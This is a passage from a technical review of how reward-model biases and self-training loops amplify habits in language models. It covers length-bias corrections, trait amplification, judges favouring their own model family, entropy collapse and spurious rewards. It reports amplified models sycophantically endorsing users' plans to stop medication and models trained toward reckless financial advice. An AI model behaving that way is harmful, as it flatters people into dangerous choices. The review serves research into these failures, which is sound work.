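The simplest correction is to change the comparisons used to train the reward model. Singhal and colleagues balanced their datasets so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On Stack, this cut answers from 257 to 148 tokens, and judges preferred them to answers from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data was barely better than chance at predicting raters' choices. On RLCD, its scores still correlated with length at 0.62, so balancing the data didn't guarantee a reward model that was neutral about length.

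Another approach trains a reward model with two outputs, or heads, one for quality and one for the unwanted feature. The sum of the two scores predicts the rater's choice. An extra term in training pushes the quality score's correlation with the feature towards zero and increases the other score's correlation with it, so that developers can use the quality score alone. Zhang and colleagues adapted this method from length to formatting. The reward model's preference for bold text fell from 89% of test pairs to 50.5%, and its preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy on other comparisons. Deleting every training pair that contained either pattern reduced the preferences just as well, but it removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues used the corrected reward model to rank existing models and did not train a policy against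 it.

Developers can also penalize length during policy training instead of changing the reward model. Liu and colleagues add 0.02 to a pair's margin in DPO for each token by which the chosen answer is longer. If it is 100 tokens longer, training treats the pair as though the policy already favored the chosen answer with a probability of 88%, and so raises that answer's probability less. They applied the penalty from the second round on. Answers stayed near 2,000 characters (2,058, 1,938 and 2,045), and the length-controlled win rate rose from 29.4% to 50.5%.

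The penalty offset the reward model's preference for length but didn't remove it. When the same reward model picked the best of 64 answers from the final policy, the average length rose from 2,045 to 2,340 characters.

Chen and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from each answer's implied reward before choosing the best and worst. They searched for the penalty that made chosen and rejected answers most nearly equal in length, which changed the average difference from 1,031 characters to −21. After one round of training on the new pairs, answers averaged 2,109 characters and the length-controlled win rate was 18.9%, compared with 2,570 characters and 13.3% without the penalty. Doubling the penalty cut answers to 876 characters and the win rate to 14.4%. A penalty tuned for one round may not suit the next, so they repeated the search each round.

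Length penalties also interact with GRPO's group average. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) considers a reward that is zero for wrong answers and falls with length for correct ones. If half the answers in a group are correct and those average 1,000 tokens, GRPO in effect compares each correct answer with a length of 500 tokens, so a correct answer of average length is penalized as if it were 500 tokens too long.

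### When corrections overshoot or shift the problem

A judge can also favor short answers. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), the chosen answer was the shorter one in 68% of pairs, and one DPO run cut the average answer length from 237 characters to 75. Training only on pairs whose lengths differed by at most 30 characters still reduced the average to 121, because the judge also favored a colloquial style, which tends to be brief. Adding a term that rewards imitation of the chosen answers brought the average back up to 156 and kept the style.

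Some corrections increase the bias they target. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applied a length correction to a reward model on data unlike the data used to fit it, and the correlation between score and length rose from 0.37 to 0.44.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows why standard checks can miss such failures. It re-tests a published correction for length bias on five reward models. Across pooled answers to many prompts, the correction cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But a policy learns by comparing answers to the same prompt, and on that comparison the four strongest reward models favored shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, the new bias was larger than the original one. On mathematics questions, all five still favored longer answers.

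Removing one preference can also strengthen the effect of another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. With the largest penalty, answers shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, even though its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy. A length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from the policy having less room to work out an answer.

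A penalty on length could also favor sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues found that, among answers to people whom other users had judged to be at fault, those endorsing the person were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. However, sycophancy did not change significantly in their own training runs.

They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to rule out a shift to another feature. They recommend optimizing against the corrected reward model and measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers. In iterated training, developers who check only the feature they meant to correct could spend each round removing a habit that the previous correction encouraged.

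## Experiments on models trained on their own outputs

A model can also train on text it wrote itself, with no reward model involved. If a habit grows under those conditions, copying alone is enough to amplify it. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues tested this broadly in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They found that plain imitation was roughly idempotent, meaning that repeating it changed little further. The main exception was a form of DPO that always preferred the model's own recent answers.

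### Seven traits and three kinds of training

Roe and colleagues first finetuned models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, each on examples of one of seven traits: mystical bliss, hopelessness, superstitious faith in luck, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about NVIDIA stock, and "misalignment", which here meant reckless advice, mainly about money. The resulting "seed model" then generated the training data for the next model, which generated the data for the one after it, and so on.

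The experiments ran this loop with three training methods, which were supervised finetuning, document training and direct preference optimization (DPO). In supervised finetuning, a fresh copy of the initial model learned to imitate the previous model's answers to questions about everyday dilemmas. Document training worked the same way, except that the models wrote free-form documents from neutral openings such as "Teenager wins national science competition". This simulates AI-written web pages ending up in the training data of later models.

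GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 test prompts from 1 to 100 for trait strength and for coherence. A run counted as amplification if the trait score was at least 15 points above the seed model's in any cycle from the fourth onwards. Roe and colleagues chose 15 points to exceed the ordinary variation between runs. One high score in a late cycle is enough, so the definition is more likely to overcount amplification than to miss it.

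### Imitation mostly preserved or weakened the traits

Under supervised finetuning, the traits usually persisted or faded. With 250 or 1,000 sampled answers per cycle, the bliss trait stayed roughly constant, and in some runs it lasted 20 cycles without growing. The theory predicts this, since imitation without any preference should, on average, at most preserve a trait.

The exceptions occurred with very little data. The faith in luck amplified when 24 examples had instilled it and each later model learned from 30 or 40 answers. With 26 examples, it decayed to almost nothing by the sixth cycle. Hopelessness was just as erratic. It rose from near zero to between 83 and 99 in some runs, but collapsed in runs with two more or two fewer examples.

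A likely reason is that trait scores rise very steeply with the number of examples. In one case, 14 examples of hopelessness produced a score of about 5, 16 produced about 40, and 18 produced more than 80. When a model is partway up this slope, 30 sampled answers that are by chance slightly gloomier than average can make the next model much gloomier, while slightly more cheerful ones can make the trait vanish. Larger samples would even out these chance differences, which fits the steadier results with 250 or more answers.

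Roe and colleagues also repeated some runs with new random seeds. They kept the original seed model in half of the repeats and retrained it in the other half.

| Trait | Amplified, same seed model | Amplified, retrained seed model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, each cycle continuing from the last model | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
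| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Luck | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| NVIDIA pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

The last column may understate how often amplification occurs. Because the slope is so steep, many retrained seed models never acquired the trait, so there was nothing to amplify. The middle column is a better test of the loop itself, and its results depend heavily on the trait.

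Document training amplified a trait in 12 of 270 trials (4%). The trait was bliss in five of these trials, pessimism about NVIDIA in five and misalignment in two. In the two clearest cases, training on 30 documents per cycle amplified the trait, but training on 50 did not. Changing the batch size or the learning rate usually removed the effect.

### DPO with a built-in preference for recent answers

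In the DPO experiments, the latest model generated the chosen answer in every pair, and the initial model generated the rejected one. Each training cycle started from the latest model and also used it as the reference, so the reference changed every cycle.

Traits now grew stronger across a wide range of settings. Bliss and faith in luck started close to the initial model's level and kept rising over successive cycles, reaching the top of the scale in some runs. Misanthropy rose moderately, and misalignment hardly rose at all. Faith in luck also grew stronger when the rejected answers came from the model two versions back, which differs much less from the latest one.

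When each cycle instead restarted from the initial model, the traits amplified in only one setup, which used a large set of pairs and a learning rate that never decreased. Even then, the rise stopped after the second cycle.

The exact solution for DPO suggests why restarting matters so much, although Roe and colleagues do not derive it. Call the latest model π and the initial model π₀. In a shuffled pair of answers A and B, the log-odds that A is the chosen one are

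log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))

A perfect Bradley–Terry fit therefore gives each answer y the reward log(π(y)/π₀(y)). If the trait is the only difference between the two models, its reward gap equals the rise in its log-odds so far, x. In the two-variable model described earlier, this means that the initial gap d is zero and the coupling k is exactly 1. One cycle then gives

restarting from the initial model: next x = β × x

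continuing from the latest model: next x = (1 + β) × x

If β is 0.5 and x starts at 1, after three cycles x falls to 0.13 with restarts and rises to 3.4 without them. Continued training amplifies the trait at any β, but restarted training does so only if β is above 1. The nominal values of β in these experiments were between 2.5 and 40, but a typical cycle used at most 160 pairs, once each, so the effective value was probably far lower.

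Restarting changed both the model each cycle trained and the reference it was compared with, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. But Roe and colleagues found no amplification when they kept training one model on its own documents without any rejected texts, so continued training was not enough by itself.

The DPO result also depends on a preference that the experimenters imposed. They used a rule that always declared the latest model's answer the winner, rather than having a rater or reward model compare the answers. By design, then, the preference for the trait grew with the trait. Roe and colleagues describe this as a stylized version of a world in which users consistently prefer the newest model's answers. Their experiment shows what such a preference would do to a model, but not whether real users or reward models would develop one.

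### The cost in coherence

Amplified traits often ruined the text. Under supervised finetuning, the model with the strongest "lucky" trait produced almost nothing but lucky emojis, and models with the "hopeless" trait repeated "I'm sorry" or echoed the prompt. Developers would quickly notice such failures in a deployed system.

Continual DPO did less damage. Coherence scores generally stayed high, though the style became repetitive and sentences were very short by the fourth cycle. Coherence collapsed in some runs with weak penalties and many pairs, and models trained at high learning rates also became incoherent.

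Sycophancy is the most worrying of the supervised cases because the text stayed fluent. Amplified models praised users who planned to stop their medication or replace surgery with essential oils, and never advised against these plans. Loss of coherence is therefore not a reliable safeguard against sycophancy, which is perhaps the trait raters are most likely to reward.

### Two studies in which bias grew

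Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, found steadier growth in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They finetuned it on 1,518 American political articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then rewrote the articles by continuing them in blocks of 64 tokens and trained on the result. They repeated this for ten generations and used a classifier to label each article's political leaning.

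Before finetuning, the classifier labelled 47% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning, 48% as centrist and about 5% as left-leaning. After finetuning on the balanced human articles, the right-leaning share was 54.5%, and it rose well above that in later generations. In one example, a critical article about Donald Trump's immigration policy had turned into praise of Trump by the fourth generation.

The text also deteriorated and was largely incoherent by the tenth generation. A classifier trained on real journalism may not label such text meaningfully, so the early generations are better evidence than the late ones. In the 2024 version, mixing in 10% real articles or keeping all earlier training data prevented both the political drift and the loss of quality. The abstract of the published version, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), instead reports that the drift continued even when these measures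 preserved quality.

The second study, *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), directly compared restarted and continued training. The researchers trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 short biographies covering 28 professions, then on biographies that the model wrote. In one version, the model continued a human biography from its first 30 tokens. In another, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three human examples. The researchers tested the model by having it pick a person's profession from two options. For each profession, they measured the difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies, then combined these differences into one gap by taking their root mean square.

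The table gives that gap in percentage points. Cycle 0 is the model trained once on human biographies.

| Cycle | Human text only | Restarted, completions | Restarted, whole biographies | Continued, completions | Continued, whole biographies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 17.4 | 16.4 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
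| 3 | 12.4 | 14.2 | 18.2 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 18.3 | 19.7 | 20.4 | 13.9 |
| 5 | not run | 17.9 | 18.9 | 19.4 | 13.5 |

Further training on human text did not widen the gap, so the model-written text seems to be responsible for the widening. With restarts and completed biographies, 4.3 of the 4.7 points came in the first cycle, so the growth doesn't look like a runaway.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that continued training amplifies bias more strongly and steadily than restarting. This held for completed biographies, where the final gap was 19.4 with continued training and 17.9 with restarts. For whole biographies, however, the gap was smaller with continued training (13.5) than with restarts (18.9). By then the continued model scored 24.6% on a general knowledge test where guessing gives 25%, and it was also worse at identifying professions. Its gap may have narrowed because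 it was failing at the task altogether.

These figures are also noisy. Each column appears to come from a single run, and a few professions strongly influence the gap. For nurses in the continued run with completed biographies, the advantage for women's biographies grew from 9 to 43 points over five cycles, which looks like a stereotype getting stronger. But for fashion models in the same run, a 21-point advantage for women's biographies became a 24-point advantage for men's between the fourth and fifth cycles.

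### Why the results differ

One difference between these experiments is the source of the bias. Roe and colleagues added traits that the initial model barely had, so every restart from that model pulled the next one back towards not having them. Before the other experiments began, GPT-2 already leaned to the political right and Qwen already associated professions with men or women, so the starting model was a source of the bias. Roe and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Ren and colleagues that, in a Bayesian model of repeated learning, biases in a model's prior grow over generations. The starting model's bias can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen's gap was 10.3 before any of the training and later reached 18 or more.

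The way a model generates text can also act as a weak preference. Two of Wang and colleagues' three methods searched for the most probable continuation, and the third excluded the least probable words. All three favor what the model already tends to write. Proskurina and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.9, which divides the log-odds between any two words by 0.9. If a model picks "he" over "she" 60% of the time, and each new model copies the samples exactly, the share of "he" reaches 66.5% after five cycles without anyone comparing answers.

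Wang and colleagues isolated this effect in a simulation. They repeatedly fitted a curve to samples from the previous curve, giving more weight to values that the previous curve made more probable. The fitted curves started from unbiased data with an average of 0.5, but drifted towards the biased starting model's average of 0.6 and narrowed with each generation. Without the weights, the curves stayed where they were. As with Roe and colleagues' DPO, the bias grew only with some preference for the model's existing output.

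The studies also set different standards for what counts as growth. Roe and colleagues ignored any rise below 15 points on their scale, while the largest rise Proskurina and colleagues found was about 7 points on theirs. The scales measure different things, but similarly small, lasting increases could have occurred in Roe and colleagues' runs without counting as amplification.

### Judges that favor familiar text

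The preference that Roe and colleagues imposed could arise naturally if judges favor outputs that resemble the current policy's. Language model judges tend to favor their own outputs, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls self-preference. This tendency is hard to measure because a judge may prefer its own answers because they are better.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem for families of related models. They collected 9,312 judgements on pairs of answers, using larger and smaller versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Judges saw answers from their relatives but never their own. Differences in answer quality distorted the obvious measure of bias, which compares how often a judge favors its own family's answers with how often it favors the rest. Qwen looked very biased by this measure, at 16 points,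 and Yi not at all, mainly because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

Awuni and colleagues compared four judges' verdicts on the same answers. Yi's answers won 49.7% of the time with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the other three, counting ties as half a win.

| Family | Extra support from its own judge (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma | 8.4 |
| Yi | 7.6 |
| Qwen | 7.6 |
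| Llama | 3.4 |
| Average | 6.7 |

The average effect was about 0.27 in log-odds, nearly three times the gap of 0.1 for "notably". The effect did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues controlled for answer length, estimated quality or, on a subset of pairs, the verdicts of human raters. The judges also picked a different winner in 55% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. Awuni and colleagues counted those pairs as ties, which probably hides part of the family preference.

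Familiarity seems to explain much of the effect. On average, the judge assigned tokens in a relative's answer about twice the probability it assigned tokens in another family's answer. Once Awuni and colleagues accounted for this, the family effect fell by 61%, from 0.30 to 0.12 in the model with full controls. They treat this as a correlation and do not claim that familiarity causes the preference.

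If it does, a judge built from the latest policy would tend to favor what the policy has just learned to write, and k would be positive. These figures give a very rough estimate of k. Awuni and colleagues measured familiarity on the first 400 characters, or about 100 tokens. Over that length, a difference of 0.69 in log-probability per token adds up to about 69. This difference went with a preference of about 0.18, which is less than 0.003 per unit of log-probability. At β = 10 with a fixed reference, a runaway requires k to be at least 0.1, so this kind of familiarity would be far too weak to cause one, even if the preference is twice as large as measured because of ties. With a moving reference, any positive k is enough in theory, but the preference would grow very slowly.

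The estimate assumes, perhaps wrongly, that one distinctive word affects a judge no more than the same amount of probability spread over a whole answer. It also comes from models that Awuni and colleagues prompted to act as judges, and a reward model trained from the policy could behave differently. The self-rewarding models described earlier would allow a direct test.

### Users and models that reinforce each other

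Human raters might also come to share a model's tendencies. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that models learn beliefs from users, repeat them to users with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs again, until a population settles on a false belief that evidence can no longer change.

In their mathematical model, each user repeatedly takes noisy measurements of some quantity and also consults an AI, which forms its view by combining the users' views. Users treat the AI as an independent source, so they count their own evidence twice without knowing it. If N − 1 users each give the AI's stated confidence a weight of λ₂, and the AI gives each user's a weight of λ₁, the outcome depends on

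(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth, but if it is above 1, they are certain to settle on a wrong value. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push it above 1, although Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows.

Above the threshold, the group's confidence multiplies each round while real evidence only accumulates steadily, so errors in the first few measurements come to outweigh everything that follows. This differs from runaway amplification because the group's certainty keeps growing while its belief freezes. The belief is always a weighted average of the measurements, so it can't move outside their range.

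Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, which discussed contested questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy summarized their views and presented the summary as expert opinion. Over 200 rounds, the group moved toward one extreme on all four topics, to around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the experimenters told the agents how far to trust the expert, so here too they supplied the feedback themselves.

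The evidence from real users is weaker. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured how varied these concepts were, focusing on morality, politics and religion, and found that variety on those subjects fell over time in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5 conversations.

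They then checked whether the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a newer version of a model, which would have learned from more recent human data. It did so on their main measure at all three switches they could test. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety were lower after version updates, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. Those two were about 0.14 standard deviations per update, relative to the variation the analysis left unexplained.

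A new version of a chatbot can change what people use it for without changing what they believe, and Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred. The data also record what users wrote about, not which of two answers they would prefer, so they can't be used to estimate k. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomized experiments with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. These experiments could also measure k if each group then compared the same pairs of answers.

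## Entropy collapse: measurements of lost variety during training

Every form of amplification described so far depends on variety in the policy's answers, and reinforcement learning tends to reduce that variety. Most measurements of this reduction come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics or coding problem and rewards it if correct. These runs have no learned reward model, so they show how the policy changes but not how a retrained reward model would respond.

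### Policy entropy

Researchers measure variety by policy entropy. If a policy chooses among options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy of the choice is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Suppose four words could come next in a sentence. If they are equally likely, the entropy H is 1.39. If the policy picks one of them 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, H is 0.17. The effective number of options, e^H, is 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second.

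Developers usually average H over all the tokens in a batch of answers. The average is low even before reinforcement learning, because context largely determines most tokens. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of about 0.37 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training with GRPO and 0.02 after.

The entropy of a single feature can rise, rather than fall, as a habit spreads. For the presence of the word "notably", entropy is 0.10 nats when 2% of answers contain it, 0.69 at 50% and 0.10 again at 98%. A rare habit therefore adds variety until half of the answers have it, and reduces variety after that.

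### Why training lowers entropy

Suppose a policy solves a problem by method A 80% of the time and by method B 20% of the time, so its entropy H is 0.50. One update multiplies the odds of the better-scoring method by 1.65 (e^0.5). If A scores higher, its share rises to 87% and H falls to 0.39. If B scores higher, A's share falls to 71% and H rises to 0.60. Entropy falls when the answers that score above average are mostly the ones the policy already favors. This is common in pretrained models, whose most probable answers tend to be their better ones.

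Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give a general formula:

change in H ≈ −η × Cov(log π, A)

Here η is the size of the update, π is an answer's current probability and A is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. In the example, with η = 0.5 and a reward difference of 1, the formula predicts that entropy falls by 0.11 if answer A scores higher and rises by 0.11 if answer B does. The exact changes are −0.11 and +0.10. This formula applies to natural policy gradient. For the ordinary policy gradient, π × A replaces A, which gives more weight to probable answers.

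Cui and colleagues tracked the covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B. It stayed positive throughout and was larger on easy problems, where the model's confidence better predicted correctness. A few tokens contributed far more than the rest. At the first step, the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 across all tokens.

The derivation assumes that each option's probability can be adjusted separately, but in a real network an update to one option also affects others. Even so, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) found in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* that a version of the formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between saved checkpoints in 95.5% of cases, excluding failed runs.

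### The entropy–performance law

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the improvement in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Accuracy on held-out problems, R, closely followed

R = −a × e^H + b

where a and b are constants fitted for each model and dataset. If entropy runs out completely, R reaches b − a, so the law implies a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose a is 0.3 and b is 0.8. Accuracy is then 25% at an entropy of 0.6, 43% at 0.2 and 50% at zero. Using up the first two-thirds of the entropy gains 18 points, and the last third can gain only 7 more.

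For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point. Three different training algorithms gave the same curve. But Cui and colleagues doubt that the law is universal, because groups that used other models or training data had seen different patterns.

A close fit also doesn't show that falling entropy causes accuracy to rise. Both quantities change quickly at first and then flatten, so a smooth curve could connect them even if neither affected the other. A better test is to keep entropy high and see whether accuracy still improves.

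Jin and colleagues added a bonus for entropy whenever it fell below its starting level. The final entropy was 0.31, compared with 0.02 for ordinary GRPO. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was almost the same, at 45.4% and 45.0%, so the model could improve without losing its entropy. However, it scored 6.3% on coding problems, which were not in the training, compared with 12.4% for ordinary GRPO.

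Yu and colleagues compared six algorithms on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that final entropy did not predict which algorithm would give the highest accuracy. One algorithm drove entropy close to zero early in training and still reached 61% and 71% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

Average entropy is a poor measure of useful variety partly because it also counts variety among mistakes. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct and identical, and the other half are spread evenly over 100 different mistakes. The entropy of a complete answer is 3.0 nats. If training makes every answer correct, entropy falls to zero, even though the policy has lost only mistakes. In Yu and colleagues' runs, failed answers had higher token entropy than successful ones. But the effective number of distinct correct strategies also shrank in every trained model they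 could assess, so some of the lost variety was useful.

Keeping entropy high doesn't necessarily preserve that useful variety. On an instruction-following test, Jin and colleagues' original model produced at least one acceptable answer in 64 attempts for 80.5% of prompts. Ordinary GRPO reduced this to 70.4%, and a version that ended with 30 times as much entropy reduced it to 66.2%.

### Which updates cause the collapse

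Jin and colleagues traced the collapse to tokens with positive advantages. Probable tokens dominate the sampled answers, so rewarding sampled tokens mostly makes probable tokens more probable. Penalizing sampled tokens moves probability to the alternatives. Entropy ended at 0.015 when the researchers trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or more, and at 0.88 when they trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or less. Both versions were about 2 to 3 points less accurate than ordinary GRPO.

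Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, explain why the two effects don't balance in GRPO, even though its advantages average zero within each group of answers. The policy is consistently more confident in the answers with positive advantages, and confidence makes the effect on entropy larger. The paper also describes a feedback loop in which a slightly favored solution appears more often in the samples, gets reinforced more and becomes more favored still. This resembles a runaway, but the growth happens under a constant preference, since the reward for a correct answer never changes.

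### Clipping and rounding

Part of the collapse comes from clipping, a feature of algorithms such as PPO and GRPO. These algorithms often use one batch of answers for several updates. To keep the policy from moving too far, they compare each token's new probability with its old one and stop pushing once the ratio leaves a range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. A token with a probability of 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%, but a token at 90% can never reach it, because 1.2 × 90% is more than 100%. The upper limit therefore mainly limits how much rare tokens can rise, while the lower limit keeps them from falling further.

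*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the upper and lower clipping limits separately in mathematics training. Removing the upper limit raised entropy, and removing the lower limit reduced it. In Jin and colleagues' runs, raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 increased the final entropy from 0.02 to 0.54.

Rounding errors can also reduce entropy. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that common training software rounds log probabilities to a 16-bit format called BF16. Equal positive and negative errors in a log probability don't cancel in the ratio. Errors of +0.1 and −0.1 multiply it by 1.105 and 0.905, for an average of 1.005. Ratios are therefore slightly too high on average, so tokens reach the upper limit too early and the lower limit too late. Both effects reduce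 entropy.

Petrenko and colleagues corrected the rounding and switched training to FP16, a more precise 16-bit format. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has a higher upper clipping limit, entropy collapsed before these changes and rose after them. The comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed, but it suggests that some reported collapses were partly software artifacts and not a necessary result of pursuing reward.

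### Methods that keep entropy up

The traditional remedy for entropy collapse is to add an entropy bonus to the training objective, but it is hard to find the right size for the bonus. Cui and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. At 0.005 entropy was stable, but accuracy was no better than with other methods. A KL penalty towards the original model also stabilized entropy, but it lowered accuracy. They set this penalty to zero by default, as many developers of reasoning models do. Without it, training lacks the main mechanism that would return an unwanted habit to its original frequency.

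More recent methods are more selective:

- Clip-Higher, which comes from DAPO, raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28.
- Clip-Cov, from Cui and colleagues, leaves a random selection of tokens with very high covariance out of each update.
- KL-Cov, also theirs, applies a KL penalty only to the tokens with the highest covariance.
- Jin and colleagues give positive-advantage tokens less weight when entropy is below a target and more when it is above.
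- Li and colleagues discard positive-advantage answers when entropy is too low and negative-advantage answers when it is too high. They lower the target gradually during training.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead vary the clipping limits with each token's probability, so that entropy first rises and then falls (*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*). The table shows the percentage-point change in average accuracy relative to GRPO. Each study used its own set of mathematics benchmarks.

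| Study and model | Clip-Higher | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov | Study's own new method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | +0.2 | +1.8 | +2.0 | Clip-Cov and KL-Cov |
| Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | +1.4 | +4.5 | +6.4 | Clip-Cov and KL-Cov |
| Jin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | +0.2 | +1.0 | not tested | +6.3 |
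| Chen, Shi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +2.2 | +1.7 | not tested | +4.7 |

In every row, the best result came from a method that the study itself introduced. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov did less well when other groups tested them, but those groups used smaller models than the 32-billion-parameter one on which Cui and colleagues saw the largest gains.

The advantage of Li and colleagues' method over GRPO may be clearer in long runs. In their experiments, between 100,000 and 400,000 training samples, accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 13.1% to 16.2% with their method and went from 9.9% to 9.4% with GRPO.

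### Habits that grew under random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards.

They also tracked the model's existing habit of reasoning by writing out code without running it. Under spurious rewards, the share of answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90%, which multiplies the odds by at least 4.8. In the exact solution for one round, a reward gap of about 0.16 at β = 10 would have the same effect. That is larger than the gap of 0.1 assumed for "notably". But a random reward has no gap, so a behavior can become much more common even if neither the raters nor a reward model prefers it.

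Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping. If rewards are random, upward and downward pushes on token probabilities should cancel out on average. Clipping removes some of these pushes, but unevenly for common and rare tokens, which can leave a net push towards what the model already does.

Researchers disagree about whether clipping fully explains the effect, at least for the gains in accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute. One rival explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the gains from random rewards also disappeared on the newer 2025 AIME. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that spurious rewards make the model retrieve memorized answers.

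*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training problems did not overlap with Qwen's training data. The 2026 conference version reports that clipping under spurious rewards reduces entropy, but that lower entropy alone is not enough to improve accuracy. Another explanation is that the clipping effect is too small to matter and the model's initial strength decides the outcome.

Shao and colleagues found that the rewards that worked for Qwen often failed for Llama 3 and OLMo 2. However, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to raise one OLMo 2 checkpoint's accuracy from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, even though the training prompts contained only random tokens after an instruction to solve a math problem. Removing the instruction changed the results sharply. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Memorized questions can't easily explain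 this, since the training contained no real questions. It seems more likely that the instruction brought out a way of answering that the model already had, and training made it habitual.

These results mean that a rise in a feature like the word "notably" during training is not evidence of a reward gap. Developers could check whether the reward model caused the rise by repeating the run with random rewards. If the word's frequency rises just as much, the reward model is not responsible.

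### Lost variety as a brake and a lock

Loss of variety slows the growth of a weakly preferred feature. GRPO can favor "notably" only when a group contains answers with and without it. If half of the answers to a prompt have the word, less than 1% of groups of eight will all have it or all lack it, but that rises to 85% of groups if 98% of answers have it. Updates in general also get smaller. Chen, Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Shen that the size of the policy gradient is at most twice the entropy, so a fall in entropy from 0.37 to 0.02 lowers the maximum about 18-fold.

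A retrained reward model needs mixed pairs, in which only one of two answers to the same prompt contains a given word, but these can be scarce even when half of all answers contain it. If "notably" appears in 98% of answers to half of the prompts and 2% of answers to the others, only about 39 of 1,000 random pairs are mixed, compared with about 500 if it appears in half of the answers to every prompt. Collapse can therefore stop selection at any frequency, and a feature may level off at 50% because the policy has settled on one way of answering each prompt.

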